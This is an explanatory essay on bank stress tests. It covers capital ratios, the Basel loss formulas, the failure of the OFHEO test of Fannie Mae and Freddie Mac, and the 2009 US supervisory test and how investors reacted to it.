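# Bank stress tests as worst-case regulation, and whether they could govern AI developers

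## Bank capital, expected losses and the idea of a stress test

A bank stress test estimates what would happen to a bank's losses, income and capital in a specified bad scenario, usually a deep recession. *Stress-testing banks*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and use, describes the tests as forward-looking exercises that evaluate the impact of "severe but plausible adverse scenarios" on financial institutions. Banks ran such tests for themselves before the 2008 financial crisis. Since 2009, supervisors in the United States and Europe have run them on the largest banks, published results, and made banks that did badly raise capital.

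Other banking rules are based on the loss a bank should expect in an average year, or on a loss so large that it should occur only with some small chosen probability. Those rules still apply alongside the stress tests, which are hard to understand without knowing them.

### Capital and the CET1 ratio

A bank's assets are mostly the loans it has made and the securities it has bought. It pays for them partly with other people's money (deposits, bonds, loans from other banks) and partly with its owners' money, which is its capital. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, explains that capital is a form of funding, not an asset, and that it differs from other funding in its ability to absorb losses. The primer warns that talk of a bank "holding" or "setting aside" capital can mislead, because it suggests cash in a vault. If a borrower fails to repay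 $1bn, the bank's assets shrink by $1bn while its debts to depositors stay the same, so the owners' part shrinks by the whole amount. Once that part is gone, the bank is insolvent. A bank that still has capital can also run out of cash to repay depositors, but that is a separate problem, one of liquidity.

Suppose a bank has lent $100bn to large companies, funded by $89bn of deposits and other debt and $11bn of capital. Lending to companies is riskier than lending the same amount to a solid government, so supervisors multiply each asset by a weight for its riskiness and add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets. A $100m loan with a weight of 50% counts as $50m. If the example bank's average weight is 100%, its risk-weighted assets are also $100bn. Its common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio is the most loss-absorbing kind of capital (chiefly ordinary shares and retained profits)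 divided by risk-weighted assets, which is 11% in this example.

Real banks look much like this. In 2026 the Bank of England reaffirmed a benchmark for the British banking system equivalent to a CET1 ratio of around 11%. The 32 large banks in the 2026 stress test of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, started from an aggregate ratio of 12.8%. The regulatory minimum is 4.5%.

A bank's capital ratio depends on its risk weights as much as on its capital. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* of 2025, the average risk weight at British banks had fallen by 7½ percentage points since the beginning of 2016, as banks changed the composition and riskiness of their balance sheets. The same fall at the example bank, from 100% to 92.5%, would raise its CET1 ratio to 11.9% without any new capital. The bank would be safer only if the lower weights were accurate.

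### Expected and unexpected losses

Some borrowers default every year, good years included. The average loss that a bank should reckon with is its expected loss. International banking standards come from the Basel Committee, a body of national supervisors, and the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) splits expected loss into three factors:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost on default × amount owed

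If 1% of the example bank's borrowers default in a year, and the bank loses 40% of what each defaulter owes, the expected loss is 1% × 40% × $100bn, or $0.4bn a year. Banks treat this as a cost of doing business. They charge for it in the interest rate and deduct amounts called provisions from profit in advance to cover it.

The actual loss in a given year is usually near or below the expected loss, but occasionally far above it. The excess is called the unexpected loss. Banks hold capital to absorb it, because borrowers would not pay interest rates high enough to cover all of it.

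Expected loss is a poor guide to how much a bank can lose in a bad year. In its note, the Basel Committee compares two loan portfolios with the same average loss. Losses on loans to households barely change from year to year, because households tend to default for unrelated reasons. Losses on loans to large companies stay low for years and then jump, because those companies all depend on the state of the economy.

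The Basel II rules of 2004 handle this by choosing a probability. For banks that have permission to use their own estimates of default, the Committee set a confidence level of 99.9% over one year, meaning that a bank should lose more than its capital on average once in a thousand years. The formula converts the average default rate, 1% at the example bank, into the default rate of a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. The conversion depends on how closely borrowers follow the general economy. For large companies the rules set this correlation between 12% and 24%, and at a default probability of 1% it is about 19%. The default rate in such a bad year is then about 14%, so the bank loses 14% × 40% × $100bn, or $5.6bn. Provisions and interest income should already cover $0.4bn of this, which leaves $5.2bn of unexpected loss for capital to cover.

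Longer loans need more capital, because the borrower's finances have more time to deteriorate. If the example bank's loans run for four years, the formula raises the requirement to about $7.9bn. Multiplying that by 12.5, the reciprocal of the 8% minimum for total capital, gives risk-weighted assets of about $99bn, close to the $100bn assumed above. A risk weight under these rules is therefore a rescaled estimate of a one-in-a-thousand loss.

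The thousand-year figure is only a rough guide. The Committee said it chose such a high confidence level partly because banks' estimates, and the model itself, would contain errors. The model represents the whole economy with a single factor, which it assumes follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and it treats the loan book as a large number of small exposures. It is also sensitive to the correlation. Raising the correlation from 19% to 24% increases the example bank's one-in-a-thousand loss from $5.6bn to $7.0bn, while its expected loss stays at $0.4bn.

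### What a stress test asks instead

A stress test uses a fixed scenario instead of the fixed probability used in the Basel formula. Suppose a supervisor specifies a severe recession lasting about two years. During it, the example bank loses $6bn on its loans and earns $3bn from its ordinary business, so its capital falls from $11bn to $8bn. If its risk-weighted assets stay at $100bn, its CET1 ratio falls from 11% to 8%. The supervisor compares this low point with a pass mark. If the pass mark is the 4.5% minimum, the bank passes with $3.5bn to spare.

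The scenario loss is seven or eight times what the bank would expect to lose over two average years. Calculating it did not require an estimate of how likely the recession was.

The Federal Reserve's 2026 test has the same structure on a larger scale. In its scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and share prices fall by 58%. The 32 banks together lose nearly $708bn, and their aggregate CET1 ratio falls by 1.6 percentage points, from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. That is about half the example bank's drop.

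A scenario can also include risks that a formula for loan losses leaves out. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, study loans in Swiss francs to borrowers whose home currency is the euro. If the franc rises against the euro, these borrowers owe more in euros and may default, so a market movement can cause a credit loss. They argue that a bank can underestimate its total risk if it calculates market risk and credit risk separately and adds them, because the factors may do more harm together than the sum of what each does alone. A scenario in which the currency, interest rates and output move together can capture this effect, if whoever writes it thinks of the combination.

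The calculation also works in reverse. With the same $3bn of income, the example bank would have to lose $9.5bn for its capital ratio to fall to 4.5%, so nearly a quarter of its borrowers would have to default. A supervisor or a board can then ask what sort of event would cause that many defaults. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), a chapter of its consolidated guidelines, calls this a reverse stress test, which starts from a bad outcome such as insolvency and looks for scenarios that could lead to it.

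### How far this is a worst-case rule

A stress test resembles a rule from decision theory called maximin, because it examines a bad outcome and gives no credit for good ones. *Maximin rule of choice* (Mandle, 2015) defines the rule as identifying the worst possible outcome of each option and choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, the choice is B, and it would still be B if the chance of the bullet were one in ten million, because the rule does not take probabilities into account.

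John Rawls, the political philosopher most closely associated with the maximin rule, did not think it was a suitable guide in general. He thought it was plausible when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and would otherwise risk outcomes that are hard to accept. Banking meets these conditions only in part. A collapse of the banking system is hard to accept, and reliable probabilities for systemic crises are scarce, although supervisors have plenty of data on ordinary loan losses. But society does care about the gains it would give up. The Basel Committee's 2005 note considers the literal worst case, in which a bank loses its entire loan book in a year, and concludes that holding capital against such an unlikely event would be economically inefficient. The example bank would need $100bn of capital and could not use deposits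 to fund its lending. Sunstein's earlier essay *Maximin* reaches a similar conclusion about regulation more broadly, that the rule is likely to reduce well-being except under particular conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

Supervisors therefore test banks against something milder than the worst case. In its guidelines, the Basel Committee asks for scenarios that are "sufficiently severe but plausible", so supervisors still have to make a judgement about probability. Somebody has to decide, for example, that a 30% fall in house prices belongs in the test and a 70% fall does not. Gardiner's version of maximin also requires this kind of judgement, because it counts only realistic threats. Sunstein points out that anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic can already assign some probabilities. Breuer and colleagues make the judgement explicit by searching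 for the worst loss among all scenarios within a set distance of average conditions, where choosing the distance means deciding which scenarios are plausible. Researchers have not settled how to make that decision. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) still treats the need for scenarios to be both severe and plausible as the central difficulty.

This judgement is at least less demanding than the one the Basel formula requires. To set capital at the 99.9% level, a modeller needs the shape of the distribution of losses, including the far end, where there are almost no observations. A supervisor choosing a scenario needs only to believe that it is likely enough that banks should be able to survive it. She might think its probability is between 1% and 5% but have no view on where in that range it falls, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. This is an advantage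 of the method, but it also means that the value of a pass depends on how well the supervisor chose the scenario.

The pass mark also departs from maximin, which would require a bank to choose the portfolio with the mildest worst outcome. If the mark is 4.5%, a bank that ends the scenario at 8% passes, as does one that ends it at 10%, and both may pursue profit as they like as long as they stay above the mark.

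### The five steps of a test

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, was at the US Treasury during the first American stress test in 2009. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025) names five elements that later tests share with that one: a scenario, models of losses, an amount of capital that each bank would need, public disclosure, and a qualitative assessment of how banks plan their capital. He also describes what happened to the banks that fell short, but doesn't count this as a separate element. A test meant to change anything needs a remedy for banks that fall short, so the following steps include one in place of the qualitative assessment.

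1. Scenario. The supervisor specifies a path for the economy and the markets, with figures for unemployment, property prices, interest rates and so on.

2. Loss models. The supervisor, or the bank under the supervisor's eye, translates that path into losses and income for each bank. In the example, this is the step that turns a recession into $6bn of losses and $3bn of earnings.

3. Pass mark. The supervisor decides what capital ratio a bank must still have at the worst point. The Basel Committee's guidelines call this the capital hurdle rate and allow it to sit at the regulatory minimum or higher, and to differ between banks and between scenarios. The example bank passes at 4.5%. At 9% it would fail by $1bn.

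4. Disclosure. The supervisor publishes the scenario, the outline of the method and, in the American tests, the result for each bank by name. The guidelines advise explaining the limitations and assumptions too, so that investors do not draw ill-informed conclusions about how resilient a bank is.

5. Remedy. A bank that falls short has to do something about it, and the guidelines mention additional capital, less risk or better risk management. With a pass mark of 9%, the example bank could raise $1bn from investors. It could also shrink its risk-weighted assets to about $89bn, which would restore the ratio if its losses and income stayed the same, but at the price of lending less in a recession. In 2009 supervisors told 10 of the 19 banks they had tested to raise $75bn between them, and the Treasury stood ready with public money for any bank that could not find investors.

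## The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed before they failed in 2008

The United States had tied capital requirements to a stress test before 2009. From 2002 to 2008, a federal agency ran one every quarter on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the centre of American housing finance. By their reported figures, both companies passed every time, usually by a wide margin. The government took control of both in September 2008. In 2015, Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed the test in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* to find out why it had missed the losses.

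### The companies and the 1992 statute

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders rather than lending to home buyers themselves. They either keep the mortgages or bundle them into securities, which they guarantee so that investors are covered if borrowers default. They charged about 0.2% of the loan a year for this guarantee. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2tn of home loans. They had shareholders but also federal charters, and they could borrow cheaply because many investors assumed that the government would not let them default.

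In 1992 Congress created a supervisor for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and set two capital requirements. One was a flat minimum of 2.5% of assets plus 0.45% of guarantees. The other depended on a stress test, and Congress wrote most of the scenario itself. The U.S. Code's *Risk-based capital levels*, in the version that applied until July 2008, had these main provisions:

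- The company had to keep positive capital throughout a ten-year stress period.
- The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell or rose during the first year and stayed at the new level for the other nine. The company needed enough capital for whichever case was worse. At the low yields of the 2000s, this meant that yields either halved or rose by 75%.
- Mortgage losses across the whole country were "reasonably related" to the worst that any group of neighbouring states, with at least 5% of the population, had suffered over at least two years.
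- The company honoured its existing commitments but bought no further mortgages.
- Whatever capital the test required, the company had to have another 30% on top, to cover management and operations risk.

Congress also required the regulation to contain the test's methods and parameters in enough detail for an outsider to apply the test exactly as the director would.

OFHEO took until September 2001 to finish the rule. It chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984 as the regional benchmark. The scenario assumed that house prices would move as they had in Texas and neighbouring states between 1984 and 1993. A statistical model estimated each loan group's probability of default in every quarter. The inputs included the age of the loan, its original size relative to the value of the house, and the chance that the house was now worth less than the debt.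 OFHEO fitted the model to a 10% sample of loans made between 1979 and 1997. Every quarter, it applied the model to the companies' current loans over the ten-year scenario and calculated how much capital each company would need to stay solvent throughout.

OFHEO published every equation and parameter in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Its acting director, Mark Kinsey, had told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box", because the companies needed to anticipate their requirements and investors needed to evaluate them.

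In June 2002, OFHEO announced that both companies had passed a first run of the test, which its director called "a state-of-the-art capital standard" (OFHEO 2002). Fannie Mae needed $20.2bn of capital and had $26.3bn, while Freddie Mac needed $5.7bn and had $21.4bn. Fannie Mae later had to correct its accounts. On the revised figures, its capital in 2003 only just equalled the stress-test requirement and was below the flat minimum, so its record of easy passes was partly due to bad accounting.

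By 2008 accounting no longer explained the surpluses. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which replaced OFHEO that summer, calculated that on 30 June Fannie Mae exceeded its stress-test requirement by $19.3bn and Freddie Mac by $22.8bn. About ten weeks after that date, it placed both in conservatorship, a form of government control. The agency's director had to use his discretion to classify them as undercapitalized, because they still passed on its figures. They eventually received $187.5bn from the Treasury.

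### An estimate of one in 500,000

In March 2002 Fannie Mae published *Implications of the New Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Risk-based Capital Standard* (Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag, 2002), a paper it had commissioned from Joseph Stiglitz, who had won the Nobel prize in economics the year before, and two co-authors. They put the probability of conditions as severe as those in the test at less than one in 500,000, and possibly below one in three million. They argued that if the companies had enough capital to survive such conditions, the probability of insolvency had to be lower still, so guaranteeing $1tn of the companies' debt would cost the government less than $2m on average.

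They fitted a model to monthly Treasury yields from December 1958 to September 2000 and used it to simulate three million possible futures. When the simulations started from conditions in 2000, yields fell as far as the test assumed in only 65 of them. When the starting points were drawn from the whole period, yields fell that far and stayed down for ten years in about 30,000, or 1%. No simulation combined ten years of losses at the benchmark rate with even the initial jump in interest rates.

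That zero is based on very little evidence about mortgage losses. The public figures were annual and began in 1983, so there were fewer than 20 observations. The benchmark loss rate was more than five times the national rate in any year since 1980. A model fitted to years when losses varied little gives a national housing bust a probability near zero. If an event has not happened in 20 independent years, the record rules out (with 95% confidence) only annual probabilities above roughly 15%, even if a model fitted to that record is run three million times.

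Stiglitz and his co-authors knew that rare events are hard to analyse and that OFHEO's model might leave out something important. They answered that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the cost would be modest. The error could easily be larger than that. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, and that in this case the companies have a 5% chance of failing. The overall probability of failure is then

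0.99 × 1/500,000 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 1/2,000

which is 250 times the published figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so further precision about the one in 500,000 hardly matters.

The argument also assumed that insolvency was no more likely than the one scenario in the test. But a company that can survive one combination of interest rates and defaults may fail in another, for instance if house prices fall further while interest rates barely move. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac became insolvent even though the statutory scenario never occurred, so the estimate could have been right about that scenario without showing how much risk the government faced.

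### Why the test missed the losses

Frame and colleagues studied 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about 75% of the companies' business. They did not have access to OFHEO's own loan records, so they used a commercial database of individual mortgages that identified the two companies' loans, and checked that its averages matched official figures. They compared three versions of the default model. The first kept OFHEO's published parameters. The second used the same equations but re-estimated the parameters every quarter on the latest seven years of data. The third also included credit scores, loan documentation, local unemployment and county house prices.

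Even when given the house prices and interest rates that actually followed, OFHEO's published model predicted that only about 0.5% of loans would default over two years. The actual rate was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. Re-estimating the model alone removed about half of the error. In data from before 2000, a borrower whose loan exceeded 90% of the house's value was about four times as likely to default as one who had borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the first borrower was 16 times as likely to default, but OFHEO was still using the old relationship.

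Frame and colleagues next ran each version through the ten-year stress test to see how much capital the test would have required against these mortgages. The table gives the results as a share of the loans, for comparison with the flat minimum of 0.45%.

| Version of the default model | Capital needed when the government took over | First exceeds 0.45%, OFHEO's house prices | First exceeds 0.45%, actual house prices |
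|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's published parameters | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.70% | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | 3.70% | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

These mortgages totalled roughly $3.9tn, so the three versions imply about $20bn, $66bn and $144bn of capital. The two companies together had $98bn. Stiglitz and his co-authors had counted the 30% add-on as protection against errors in the model, but it was far too small for an error of this size.

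The house-price path was also too mild. Prices fell by 11% from peak to trough in OFHEO's scenario, but by almost 18% in reality. Frame and colleagues are reluctant to blame OFHEO, since most of the market was also surprised, and a scenario extreme enough to rule out any failure of the two companies might cost more than it was worth. They do criticise the timing, because OFHEO's scenario had house prices rising by 2% over the first ten quarters, just when new loans are most likely to default. Replacing this path with the actual one raised the ten-year default forecast by about two percentage points in every quarter. By comparison, re-estimating the model raised it by one to three points up to 2006 and by about six at the end of 2008.

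Neither correction would have given much warning before 2006. Even the most elaborate version, run on the actual crash, implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital. Frame and colleagues find this implausible and attribute it to the rule that excluded new business from the test. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. The statute allowed OFHEO to add new business from 2005, but the GAO, Congress's audit office, had advised against it in *OFHEO's Risk-Based Capital Stress Test* (2002) because the assumptions would be speculative.

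### Whether publishing the model caused the failure

Frame and colleagues suggest that OFHEO did not change the model because it had to publish everything. For any change, it had to propose a new rule, take comments and issue a final version. They add that full publication would have let the companies take risks that the model measured badly. People now debating whether the Federal Reserve should publish its models cite the case for these reasons.

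The evidence is mostly about the model's outdated parameters, which would have underpredicted defaults by just as much if the model had been secret. Frame and colleagues do not test whether the companies chose loans to exploit gaps in the published equations, so that claim remains a conjecture.

OFHEO also changed other parts of the rule in 2002, 2003, 2006 and 2008. The 2008 amendment corrected equations that OFHEO said booked profits instead of losses on some foreclosed mortgages, which significantly reduced the capital requirement. OFHEO proposed the correction in December 2007, and it took effect on 25 June 2008. OFHEO's earlier proposal, *Risk-based capital*, had already listed these equations for later adjustment, so the agency left a known problem in place for some time.

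The correction took about half a year after OFHEO proposed it. Re-estimating the default model would have needed the same procedure, because Congress required the regulation to include the model's parameters. A change that sharply raised the capital requirement would probably have taken longer, since the companies would have fought it. Even so, OFHEO had about six years and never re-estimated the model. The duty to publish the parameters can explain slow updates, but it is a less convincing explanation for why OFHEO never re-estimated them.

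Political pressure probably accounts for some of the rest. The two companies spent $172m on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. After the agency investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial budget for 2005 came with a condition that its director be replaced. This gave OFHEO reasons to avoid a fight over the model, although Frame and colleagues cite no case of the companies blocking an attempt to re-estimate it. The agency still had some power over the companies. It made both hold 30% more capital than the flat minimum after their accounting problems, then began to relax this surcharge in March 2008, as the housing market was falling.

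New kinds of loan are a weaker explanation, at least for the mortgages in the study. Loans with little proof of the borrower's income were about 10% of the companies' holdings in early 2005 and grew modestly after that. Adding credit scores and documentation to the model did not significantly change its forecasts. Most of the improvement from the added variables came from local unemployment and county house prices. The study covers only 30-year fixed-rate loans, however, and unfamiliar products may have mattered more in the remaining quarter of the business.

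In practice, the low flat minimum set the companies' capital. Freddie Mac's stress test required less than 2% of assets from 2003 to 2007, while its minimum, including the surcharge, was between 3% and 4.5%. According to FHFA's *Annual Report to Congress 2008*, the companies legally carried mortgage credit of more than 90 times their shareholders' equity, and the agency's director had asked Congress for more power over their capital in each of his three previous reports. Between 2008 and 2010 they lost $232bn of capital, or about 4.5% of the mortgages they had held or guaranteed in mid-2008. A flat requirement of 4.5% on all these mortgages would have covered the losses without any model of defaults, but it would have been ten times the 0.45% that Congress had set for guarantees and would have made mortgages more expensive.

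## The US test of 2009

The largest American banks, and the firms they had taken over, lost about $400bn in the six quarters to the end of 2008. The banks all still reported more capital than the regulatory minimum. Investors did not trust the reported figures, because they could not judge what the banks' loans and securities were worth or how the government would treat a bank that ran short of capital.

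On 10 February 2009 the Treasury announced a stress test for every American bank holding company (the parent company of a banking group) with more than $100bn of assets. The test covered nineteen firms, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets and more than half of its loans. The Treasury also offered capital to any that needed more and could not raise it privately. The Federal Reserve and two other federal supervisors ran the test, which they called the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), and published the results for each firm on 7 May.

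### The scenarios

Supervisors wrote two scenarios for 2009 and 2010. The figures come from the Federal Reserve's April 2009 design paper, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*.

| | 2009, baseline | 2009, more adverse | 2010, baseline | 2010, more adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output (GDP) | −2.0% | −3.3% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Average unemployment | 8.4% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| House prices | −14% | −22% | −4% | −7% |

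For the baseline, the supervisors averaged three surveys of professional forecasters and took house prices mainly from the futures market. For the more adverse scenario, they looked at how wrong forecasters had been since the late 1970s. That record implied a roughly 10% chance that unemployment in 2010 would be at least as high as in the scenario. The forecasters' estimates of uncertainty implied about a 15% chance that output and unemployment would both be at least as bad as in the scenario. The supervisors also put the chance of house prices ending 10% below the baseline at about 10%.

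The more adverse scenario was a one-in-ten event, measured from a baseline that was already a serious recession. The Basel formula uses a one-in-a-thousand year but starts from average conditions, so comparing the two probabilities makes the 2009 scenario look milder than it was. The design paper states that the scenario was not meant as a worst case, and many observers thought it too weak. By late April forecasters had raised their prediction for unemployment in 2010 to 9.3%, a third of the way from the baseline to the more adverse figure.

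### How supervisors challenged the banks' estimates

The banks made the first loss estimates. Supervisors gave them a guide range of two-year loss rates for each of 12 kinds of loan. In the more adverse scenario, the range was 7–8.5% for first mortgages and 18–20% for credit cards. A bank could go outside the range, but needed strong evidence to go below it. The five firms with more than $100bn of trading assets also had to revalue their positions as if the market movements of the second half of 2008 had happened again overnight.

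Banks sent in their estimates in early March, and more than 150 supervisors, economists and analysts, working in teams, spent several weeks challenging them. Each team examined one kind of asset or income across all 19 firms, so an optimistic assumption at one bank stood out. For mortgages, the teams collected credit scores, the size of each loan relative to the house's value, the year it was made and its location. They ran the data through the same models for every bank and adjusted a bank's figure where its loans looked riskier than its estimate implied. They mostly accepted the banks' estimates for credit cards. Another team examined more than 100,000 securities.

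The resulting loss rates were much harsher than the economic scenario. Over two years, the 19 firms would lose 9.1% of their loans. According to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), the worst two-year rate for American commercial banks since 1921 was 8.75%, in the Great Depression, when unemployment reached about 25%. Some bank officials told GAO that the loss rates implied a worse economy than the scenario did, and nearly all thought that the loss rates affected the test's severity more than the scenario, which critics had called mild in April.

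Supervisors made other cautious choices. They generally gave no credit for future cost cuts and required reserves at the end of 2010 large enough to cover the losses expected in 2011. Some banks described this as a third year of stress. Supervisors also left out new lending. In OFHEO's test, that omission had hidden the risky mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were about to buy. In 2009 it probably made the test harsher, because banks had tightened their standards and new loans were safer than old ones.

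### From $600bn of losses to $75bn of new capital

To pass, a bank had to end 2010 with Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of risk-weighted assets and Tier 1 common capital of at least 4%. Tier 1 capital includes common equity and some preferred shares, while Tier 1 common capital, a forerunner of today's CET1, excludes preferred shares. Preferred shares protect a bank less well against losses because they pay a fixed dividend and rank ahead of common shares. The government had bought $216bn of preferred shares in the 19 firms, which raised their Tier 1 capital but not their common capital.

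The results report of 7 May gives these figures for the more adverse scenario. It has the same main title as the design paper, the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). GMAC was a large car lender closely tied to General Motors.

| $bn | Bank of America | GMAC | All 19 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets, end of 2008 | 1,633.8 | 172.7 | 7,814.8 |
| Tier 1 capital | 173.2 | 17.4 | 836.7 |
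| Tier 1 common capital | 74.5 | 11.1 | 412.5 |
| Losses over two years | 136.6 | 9.2 | 599.2 |
| Part already written off in mergers | 13.3 | 0.0 | 64.3 |
| Income and reserves to absorb losses | 74.5 | −0.5 | 362.9 |
| Capital needed as of end of 2008 | 46.5 | 6.7 | 185.0 |
| Less changes since then | 12.7 | −4.8 | 110.4 |
| Still to raise | 33.9 | 11.5 | 74.6 |

Bank of America shows why the second ratio mattered. Its losses would exceed the amount already written off and the income available by about $49bn. Its Tier 1 capital would fall to about $124bn, or 7.6% of risk-weighted assets, above the 6% mark. Its common capital would fall to about $26bn, or 1.6%, and it would need about $40bn more to reach 4%. Supervisors also allowed for taxes, preferred dividends and assets that new accounting rules would bring onto the balance sheet, and put the shortfall at $46.5bn.

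The same subtraction for all 19 firms gives a net loss of about $172bn, which is less than the $185bn of capital they needed. One reason is that the $185bn is the sum of the gaps at ten firms, and surpluses at the nine that passed cannot fill those gaps. Citigroup also started below the required 4%. Its common capital was 2.3% of risk-weighted assets, so it needed $17bn to reach 4% even without further losses.

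The reduction from $185bn to $75bn is also largely due to Citigroup. Supervisors deducted $110bn for what the ten firms had done or agreed to do since the end of 2008, and for first-quarter income above what the scenario assumed. Citigroup accounted for $87bn of this, including about $58bn that came mainly from a plan, announced in February, to exchange preferred shares for common ones. The exchange improved the quality of Citigroup's capital but brought in no new money. The $75bn is what remained after these deductions, and is less than half of the shortfall that the test found.

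Banks also disputed the numbers before publication. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Federal Reserve cut some initial estimates by billions of dollars ("Banks Won Concessions on Tests", cited in Ross, Rhee and Metrick, *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C*).

The ten firms had a month to submit a plan and until 9 November to carry it out. Nine met the deadline without using the Treasury's offer. Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley each issued at least $8bn of shares and debt the day after the results. Bank of America raised $35.9bn by issuing shares, selling assets and converting preferred shares, while Citigroup covered its remaining $5.5bn entirely by converting preferred shares.

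GMAC was the exception. Supervisors had set its requirement high because they did not know what the bankruptcies of General Motors and Chrysler would cost it. Those losses were smaller than feared, and the Federal Reserve cut the requirement by $1.8bn. The Treasury still had to put in $3.8bn in December from its programme for the car industry.

During 2009, the 19 firms' common capital rose by 51%, from $412bn to $622bn, and their common ratio rose from 5.3% to 8.3%. Their total Tier 1 capital rose by only 1%, partly because several bought back the government's preferred shares. The main change was that common equity replaced weaker forms of capital.

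### The scenario and what happened

Unemployment was higher than in the more adverse scenario throughout 2009, averaging 10.0% in the fourth quarter against 9.7% in the scenario. House prices fell by only about 2% during the year, compared with more than a fifth in the scenario. Output was growing again by the third quarter.

GAO compared the banks' loan losses in 2009 with half of the two-year estimate.

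| Loan losses in 2009, $bn | Half of the two-year estimate | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 51.2 | 19.2 | −62% |
| Second mortgages | 41.6 | 26.1 | −37% |
| Commercial property | 26.5 | 13.5 | −49% |
| Business loans | 30.1 | 21.2 | −29% |
| Credit cards | 41.2 | 31.6 | −23% |
| All loans, including others | 229.4 | 141.2 | −38% |

The pattern fits the economy the banks actually faced. Losses on first mortgages, which depend heavily on house prices, were far below the estimate. Losses on credit cards, which depend more on unemployment, came closest to the estimate, and the actual loss rate of 10.1% was slightly above the guide range of 9–10% a year. The largest surprise was in trading, where supervisors had estimated a loss of about $50bn for the year and banks reported a gain of $57bn. That comparison is loose, since the reported figure includes income from trading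 on behalf of customers. Income and reserves, at $188bn, were within 4% of the estimate.

Halving a two-year estimate is crude, as GAO acknowledges, because losses are not spread evenly over the two years. The averages also hide some bad cases, such as GMAC, which lost more in several loan categories in 2009 alone than supervisors had estimated for both years.

The scenario was plausible, since the economy matched it on one of its three variables within months. The loss models overestimated losses, or at least did not miss them as OFHEO's had. But the banks' survival is weak evidence that the capital requirement was high enough, because house prices never fell as far as supervisors had assumed when they set it.

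### Whether investors learned anything

Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, used share prices to examine whether the test gave investors new information. For the days around an event, they compared each bank's return with the return that a statistical model predicted. If the difference, called the abnormal return, was large, they concluded that investors had learned something. The working-paper version, *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010), describes four events:

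- On 10 February, the Treasury announced the test and the offer of capital.
- From 23 to 25 February, the Treasury published the terms of the offer, and Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, indicated to Congress that the government would not use the results to nationalise banks.
- In late April, the Federal Reserve published the method.
- On 7 May, it published the results.

They left out GMAC, which had no listed shares, and compared the nine other firms that turned out to need capital with the nine that did not. The announcement and the method had almost no effect on either group's shares. After the clarification in late February, shares of the banks that would need capital rose significantly, but the other group's did not. So investors must have had a good idea of which banks were weak more than two months before supervisors named them.

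The shares of the weak banks rose again when the results came out, which is odd if the news was that they lacked capital. Perhaps investors had feared larger gaps. To check this, the researchers needed a measure of what investors had expected, and they used the February reaction. A bank that gained a lot from the promise not to nationalise was presumably one that investors thought was in trouble. They then estimated an equation of this form across the banks:

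abnormal return in May = a + b × announced gap + c × abnormal return in February

The announced gap is measured relative to the bank's assets. The estimate of b was negative and significant, so for a given expectation, a larger gap meant a lower return. Investors had worked out which banks were short of capital, but not how large the shortfalls were.

This is decent evidence that the results contained news, though it rests on 18 banks and on a proxy that could also reflect other things, such as how much each bank's shareholders stood to lose from nationalisation. More generally, Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015) point out in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* that a standard event study cannot distinguish small reactions from large ones in opposite directions, which cancel out in the average. The apparent lack of response to the method in April could therefore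 hide large, offsetting reactions.

*Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) makes the further claim that the information ended the panic, but only on the premise that the panic was fundamentally about inadequate information. Share-price reactions to the test cannot establish that premise. All three of the paper's researchers worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the system that ran the test.

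### Why the panic eased

Much of the recovery came before the results. The price of a credit default swap, which insures a lender against a borrower's default, is one measure of fear. At the start of March, insuring the debt of 12 of the tested firms cost an average of 6.1% of the amount insured per year. This fell to 4.2% at the start of May and 2.5% at the start of June, so just over half of the fall preceded publication. The average share price of the listed firms rose by about 54% between the start of March and the start of May, then by another 15% in May. Before publication, investors may have been anticipating good results, but they could not have been responding to the figures themselves.

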